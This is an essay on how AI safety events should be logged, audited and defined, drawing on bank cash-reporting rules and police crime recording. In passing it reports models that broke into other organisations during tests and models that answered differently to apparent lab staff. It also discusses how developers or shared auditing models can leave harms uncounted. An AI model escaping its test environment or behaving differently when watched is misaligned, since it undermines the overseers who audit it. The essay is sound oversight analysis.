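An auditor often doesn't need the text. To reconcile the invented lab's log with its bill, she needs only a request number, an account, a time and a token count. For the payment, she needs the amount, the recipient and the approval, but not the caterer's emails. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes storing hashes of a tool's inputs and outputs instead of the originals. This works only if the customer keeps the original for the auditor to check against the hash, because she can't read the content from the hash itself. Hashing also doesn't protect short, predictable values such as phone numbers well, because an attacker can try them all.

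Sampling is better for checking harmful text. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer first supply a hash of every item, and that the inspector then choose at random which items the developer must store. If the list of hashes is complete, the developer can't leave awkward conversations out of the sample. The auditor can use the entry-point count to check that the list is complete. But rare harms need large samples. If 5 in 10,000 outputs are harmful, a sample of 1,000 has about a 61% chance of containing no harmful outputs. Random samples also break up patterns that are visible only across a series of requests, so the auditor should sometimes draw whole accounts or sessions.

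Customers who won't let the developer hold their text can hold it themselves. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing looks for patterns of misuse in data on the customer's own systems, or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. If it finds something suspicious, OpenAI learns the type of activity but doesn't receive the prompts or responses. OpenAI previewed the system in August without publishing the technical details, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, so outsiders couldn't test that promise. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a similar option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Customers pay their cloud provider for that storage, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

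These systems protect privacy well, but the developer receives only a list of what its classifier flagged. Under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic likewise keeps the results of its safety classifiers but generally not the text. Like the March log, these records omit whatever the classifier misses. Sealed storage is better than deletion because the text still exists, and an auditor could examine a sample with the customer's permission. Rules for sealed storage should therefore specify in advance when the customer must open it, and require a count of requests to be kept outside the seal.

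### Internal use and training runs

When a lab's own staff use a model, or the lab trains one, there may be no customer, bill or outside recipient, so three of the table's six records become weak or disappear. The privacy objection is weaker, since much of the text comes from automated tests and the lab's own projects, though employees have a right to some privacy. The trade-secret objection is stronger, because training records can reveal how the lab builds its models.

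Certificate Transparency exempts certificates that an organisation issues for its own internal use, and Chrome's public logs don't accept them. This makes sense for a company's intranet, because outsiders' browsers wouldn't trust the certificates anyway. A similar exemption for AI would be a mistake, because a lab's internal activity can affect outsiders who never agreed to trust it, as happened when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during tests.

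For this work, the best place for a compulsory record is the exit from the test environment. If every internet connection must pass through a gateway that a separate team controls, the lab can refuse any connection that lacks a recorded approval, and the gateway will log the attempts it blocks. The Anthropic tests in which Claude was wrongly told it had no internet access would have produced an entry at the first connection, regardless of the instructions. A gateway won't record bad behavior that stays inside the environment, so the lab also needs to monitor raw outputs during training and keep a sample of them.

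An auditor should measure a lab's total activity by the chip-hours its data centres used. The lab already has to assign chips to each job, so the auditor can compare those chip-hours with the lab's list of training runs, tests and internal tools. The hardware can't show what a model said, but that matters less here because she first needs to know whether the list leaves out a job. If 5% of the chip-hours have no job attached, she can ask who was using the machines before anyone argues about whether the work was research, testing or use.

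## Who should define the events, and how precisely?

Even with a complete list of a lab's computing jobs, an auditor needs a definition of which occurrences within those jobs belong in a safety log. That definition could come from the developer, a legislator or regulator, a standards body, the auditor, or the people whom the system affects. The ideal author would understand the system, have no stake in the count, keep up with new products and be hard to lobby, but none of the five candidates meets all four criteria.

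### The developer

The company that built a system knows it best. Its engineers know how their filter tends to fail, and they can start logging a new kind of failure the day after they discover it. American accounting rules let managers define their own segments partly because managers have this kind of knowledge, and the White House accord leaves its standards to the companies that signed it.

The obvious weakness is that the developer has a stake in how many events are counted. Disclosure helps if it covers what the log leaves out. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) calls for every record an auditor relies on to include a statement of its scope: whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the record excludes and why. The developer with 212 safety events in March would then have to state that its log excludes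 dangerous replies that the filter missed. Readers would know to ask how many of those replies there were, although the statement wouldn't give them the number.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stronger check in September 2026. He wants outside evaluators to work inside frontier AI companies, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* At Anthropic, they would have access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. The proposal is about access more than definitions, but these evaluators could notice a dangerous reply that the company doesn't count.

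Maurice Chiodo of the University of Cambridge, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects embedded auditors to befriend the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University who also directs a consultancy, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also dislike Anthropic's plan to keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Amodei rules out redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable. But a company could honestly regard its filter's settings as proprietary and redact them, and the public would then see a count of events without knowing how an event was defined.

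The evaluators would need records of ordinary use as well as their own tests. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that frontier models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to work at AI labs, though the effects were small on average.

### Legislators and regulators

A law can impose one definition on every developer, which lets the public compare developers. Legislators also answer to voters rather than shareholders. The EU and California have already defined serious incidents in law. But legislators usually know less about the systems than developers do, and they may not revisit a definition for decades.

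American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the threshold was set in 1970. That sum was then worth nearly $80,000 in today's money, so the rule now catches much smaller transactions. McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025) describes a Senate bill, supported by the American Bankers Association and other industry groups, that would raise the threshold to $30,000. In July 2026 lawmakers from both parties pressed the head of FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, to raise the threshold, and she replied that the Treasury might act (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026).

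Banks have a commercial interest because reports cost money to prepare, but the evidence partly supports them. Financial institutions filed about 21.5 million of these reports in 2025, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). A 2024 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of such reports. At the 2025 volume, that share would still be more than a million reports.

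This lobbying at least leaves a record. The bill has a published text and known supporters, and legislators would have to vote on it. An AI developer, by contrast, can change its own definition of an event by editing a configuration file.

### Standards bodies

Standards bodies can bring engineers from competing companies together with auditors and academics. These bodies usually know more than a legislature and have less of a stake than any single developer. Some are already working on AI audits. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, specifies who may certify companies' systems for managing AI. AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which has its own certification for AI agents, recently announced a joint service that includes quarterly retesting.

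A private scheme with quarterly retesting can move far faster than legislation, but it depends on companies choosing it, so its owners have a reason to avoid definitions that are awkward for those companies. A committee with broader membership, like the one revising the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, can take years. Developers can afford to send staff to meetings for that long, but most of the people affected by their products can't afford to take part.

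### Auditors

An audit firm with several AI clients can see how each one counts events, and is likely to recognise an unusual definition. Desai (2026) argues in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO* that auditors themselves need clearer rules. She notes that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could accept a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers might mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose conflicts and have their work independently reviewed.

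The article discloses that Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Her firm would probably gain business from rules that favoured accredited assessors, but her warning about narrow scope holds regardless of who does the assessing.

Desai doesn't propose that auditors write the definitions, and her reasoning counts against it. She thinks that if a firm helped design a company's controls, its objectivity in assessing them deserves scrutiny. The same applies to a firm that wrote the definition of an event and then checked the log against it. An auditor who can reject an unsuitable definition, as ISAE 3000 already requires, doesn't have this conflict.

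Who pays the auditor is only part of her independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales:

- *Principal* is about who controls the auditor. Self-review scores 0, a second team in the same organisation 1, an outside firm that the developer pays 2, and an auditor whom a third party such as a regulator appoints and pays 3.
- *Substrate* is about the AI models, software and hosting that the auditor shares with the system under audit. Sharing all of them scores 0, and using a different vendor's model and tools scores 2.
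- *Evidence* is about who could have falsified the records. An agent's own account scores 0, an ordinary log under the developer's control 1, a signed log with outside witnesses 2, and records from secure hardware 3.

An audit's grade is the lowest of its three scores. Suppose the auditor of the March log works for an outside firm that the developer pays (2), uses the developer's own assistant on its servers to sort the entries (0), and relies on the developer's ordinary log (1). Her audit gets a 0. Using the same assistant matters because a model that failed to recognise a dangerous reply the first time may well miss it again.

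Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often different audits would find and report a fault that the system had missed. For the hardest type of fault, an outside firm that uses the developer's model family succeeds 8.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for an internal team with independent AI tools and records from secure hardware. These figures come from assumed probabilities, such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports a fault it has found, so they don't measure how real audits perform. They suggest that hiring an outside firm may achieve little if the firm relies on the developer's technology.

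Governments have paid more attention to who the auditor is than to who defines the events. New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software defines independent auditors only by their relationship with the company. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published in September 2026, suggests testing by people independent of the project team but doesn't specify how independent they should be.

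Even an audit with a high grade can rest on a log that covers too little. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification service that recorded hashes of web pages but stopped reading each page at about 8.4 million bytes. For 74 addresses it read exactly that much, so each hash was genuine but may have covered only the beginning of the page. They therefore keep scope separate from the grade, and when a record has no declared scope, they allow no conclusions about anything beyond what was observed.

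### The people affected

Someone who is harmed may know what happened after the conversation ended, which the developer often doesn't, and has no reason to keep the count low. Police in England and Wales have given victims' accounts special weight since 2002, when a national standard directed officers to base the decision to record a crime on the victim's evidence, not on their own opinion of it. *Crime Recording* (2014), a report by the police inspectorate HMIC, went further and recommended institutionalising the presumption that police should always believe the victim.

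Outsiders can't report what they never see, such as a reply a filter blocked, and a user who follows bad medical advice may never connect it with her illness. Some people will report trivial mistakes, and an organised campaign could send in thousands of complaints. Outside reports are therefore more useful for finding gaps in a definition than as the definition itself.

| Author | Knowledge of the system | Independence | Speed | Exposure to lobbying |
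|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High | None | Days | Pressure from its own managers |
| Legislator or regulator | Usually low | High | Often years | High, but partly visible |
| Standards body | High if engineers take part | Moderate | Months for a private scheme, years for a broad committee | Through members and funders |
| Auditor | Depends on her access | Depends on who appoints and pays her, her tools and her evidence | Weeks or months | Pressure from clients |
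| People affected | Low, but they know about the harm | High | As soon as they notice harm | Organised campaigns |

### Exact rules and the line companies really use

Whoever writes the definition has to decide how exact to make it. A rule to log "any serious safety problem" leaves a lot to judgement. A rule to log any incident with a severity score of 70 or more is easier to check, but a company then also knows exactly which score it has to stay below.

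*Classifications Manipulation and Nash Accounting Standards* (Dye, 2002) models a similar problem in accounting. Each report puts something into one of two classes, one of which companies prefer. An accounting standard sets the official requirements for the preferred class, but companies can manipulate their reports to get into it. A second standard then emerges that companies actually follow, which Dye calls the *shadow standard*.

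Suppose labs must report incidents that score at least 70 out of 100 for severity. A lab can lower a score by reading the evidence more leniently, but each point costs it $10,000 in staff time and legal risk. If avoiding a report is worth $50,000, the lab will lower a score by up to five points. Incidents that should score between 70 and 75 then go unreported, so the shadow standard, the threshold that applies in practice, is 75. A regulator who wants to hear about everything above 70 can set the official threshold at 65, but a lab that never lowers its scores would then have to report incidents between 65 and 70 too. It might be better to make lowering scores more expensive. If frequent checks raised the cost to $50,000 a point, the shadow standard would fall to 71 with the official threshold still at 70.

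A regulator can get this right only if she knows roughly what manipulation costs and what companies gain from it. Dye compares the standards that well-informed and less well-informed standard setters would choose, and works out when official standards will creep over time. He also introduces a "Nash accounting standard", based on the game theory idea of a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice.

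Dye's paper is theoretical. For the empirical study *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors at one large accounting firm about clients they believed had tried to manage their earnings, which means steering reported profit towards a desired figure. The auditors described 515 attempts.

Under precise standards, managers were more likely to structure transactions around the rule. For example, if a rule puts a lease on the balance sheet once it covers 75% of a machine's life, a manager can sign one for 74%. Under imprecise standards, managers were more likely to use other methods, such as choosing an optimistic estimate. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when managers used structuring under a precise standard or other methods under an imprecise one. This is understandable, since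 the 74% lease breaks no rule and an auditor can't easily prove that an estimate is unreasonable.

A more precise definition may therefore change how companies get around it more than whether they try. If a rule counted a session as harmful after five flagged messages, a developer could make its chat product start a new session after the fourth. If the rule said "several", the developer could argue that five wasn't enough. Nelson and colleagues also found that auditors were more likely to demand corrections from small clients, which is discouraging for audits of the largest AI companies. Their evidence unavoidably omits attempts that the auditors never noticed.

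### How American law treats split deposits

A precise rule can protect against splitting. Someone with $15,000 in cash might try to avoid the report required above $10,000 by depositing $7,500 at each of two branches. eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, the current federal rule, prevents this by treating all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution. The bank must count several transactions as one, whatever the customer's reason for splitting them, if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in cash in or cash out during one business day.

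The rule depends on what the institution knows. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* discusses a customer who sends cash through two agents of the same licensed business on one day. The business knows about both transactions, though neither agent knows about the other's.

A customer could also use two banks, or wait a day. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to evade a report. The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* allows up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The manual for bank examiners from FFIEC, a council of US financial regulators, says the ban covers cash in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days. Because the law requires a purpose of evasion, a shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening because that is what she earned that day does not break it. FinCEN's *Suspicious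 Activity Reporting* adds that a bank should report splitting as suspicious activity if the appropriate thresholds are met, and gives repeated deposits of $9,900 as an example.

AI rules could use both parts of this remedy. A regulator could require developers to add up harmful outputs that share an account or a cause within a week, whichever product or partner produced them. It wouldn't need to prove motive. It could separately forbid developers to change a unit to avoid a report, which wouldn't affect an engineer who logs sessions to save storage. The comparison is limited because banks keep records of their customers' deposits, whereas AI developers would be keeping records of their own systems' outputs.

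### What happened when inspectors traced reports of crime

Police forces, like AI developers, record the events by which the public judges them. But in England and Wales, the Home Office (the interior ministry) defines those events, rather than the police, in detailed rules on what counts as a crime and how many crimes to count. Inspectors then go through calls from the public and other reports to find crimes that the police should have recorded.

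In 2014 HMIC estimated, from a nationally representative sample of 6,880 reported crimes, that police had failed to record 19%, or more than 800,000 crimes a year. The proportion was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 cancelled crime records and found that police had been wrong to cancel 664 of them. The Home Office's rules had existed in their current form since 1998, so a detailed outside definition hadn't been enough to produce a complete record.

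HMIC's inspectors looked for dishonest manipulation caused by performance targets and found relatively little firm evidence of it, although several forces accepted that pressure to meet targets had distorted their recording in the past. The inspectors mainly blamed poor leadership, poor supervision and officers who didn't know the rules.

Regular inspections followed. The inspectorate's latest national figures are in HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*, which estimates that police recorded 94.8% of reported crime in 2023–25 but left about 285,000 crimes unrecorded in the year to March 2025. Inspectors reviewed 19,414 reports between 2021 and 2025. They also found that 2.3% of the crimes police had recorded shouldn't have been, and that some staff had recorded crimes just in case.

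Inspection probably helped raise the recording rate, but changes to the rules also contributed. Since May 2023, when a victim reports stalking, harassment or controlling behaviour together with another crime by the same person, police normally record only one crime. Here, the body that writes the definition did the bundling. The change made the recording of violent crime appear to improve, and HMICFRS couldn't directly compare the later percentages with earlier ones. However, the overall rate had already reached 92.9% in 2021–22, so most of the rise came before this change.

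Police recorded crimes much less reliably near the edge of the definition. Antisocial behaviour isn't on the list of offences that police must count, but an incident with that label may include a crime such as harassment. Inspectors checked a smaller sample of incidents that police had closed as antisocial behaviour directed at a person, and found that forces had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes involved. An AI auditor should likewise sample heavily from whatever the definition excludes, including anything a developer calls test traffic.

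Inspectors can trace only crimes that somebody reported, so the ONS, Britain's national statistics office, also publishes estimates from a survey that asks people about their experience of crime. Only 48% of those approached responded in the year to March 2026, but the ONS found that this had little effect on the reliability of its estimates. A regulator could similarly survey users of AI products, and might learn about harms that nobody had reported to a developer.

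### Dividing the work

Legislators are best placed to define events that are severe and whose meaning changes slowly, such as a death or the theft of a model's weights. A developer shouldn't be able to redefine these, and the public can wait a few years for small improvements to the wording. For harmful outputs from ordinary chat products, a standards body could set the unit of counting and a minimum list of events, and a regulator could make both compulsory. This would work best once several developers sell similar products, because engineers from different companies could then challenge one another's proposals.

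With a new kind of system, the developer may be the only one who knows what can go wrong. It should write a provisional definition of an event, publish it along with what it excludes, and accept an expiry date after which the regulator adopts or replaces the definition. The auditor should be free to look outside the definition and publish what she finds. People who report harm should learn which category the developer put the harm in, or why it didn't count as an event.

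Each police force also has a crime registrar, who oversees how staff apply the rules. In 2014, HMIC found that registrars in a few forces lacked authority. HMICFRS later found that in forces with good records, the registrar attends senior officers' management meetings. An AI developer could appoint someone similar, senior enough to overrule the managers whose products cause the events.

Somebody outside the developer should approve changes to the definition. For crime figures in England and Wales, HMIC described a steering group that recommended changes. The Home Office led the group, which included members from the police, the inspectorate and the ONS. The Home Secretary and an advisory committee on crime statistics considered its recommendations, and approved changes took effect each April. This process gives several groups a say, but the Office for Statistics Regulation notes that there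 is little public information about the many bodies concerned with the quality of crime data. An AI equivalent should publish each proposal, who asked for it and how members voted.

A developer should be able to add a new type of harmful event immediately, since waiting for approval could leave a danger unrecorded, but it should need permission to remove one. It should also need permission to change what counts as a single event, since splitting events or combining them can make a figure look better.

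Developers should also publish enough for readers to see how much a figure depends on the definition used. Burnat and Davidson suggest that an auditor who groups different versions of the same content should publish at least one comparison under a stricter rule for what counts as the same content. A safety log could similarly give one count under the official definition and another under a broader one.

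Past figures need recounting whenever the definition changes. Suppose the chat developer adopts a new definition on 1 April, and its count falls from 212 events in March to 150 in April. If a recount of March under the new definition gives 148, the assistant hasn't become any safer. If nobody kept the conversations needed for a recount, the developer should count events under both definitions for several months before dropping the old one.
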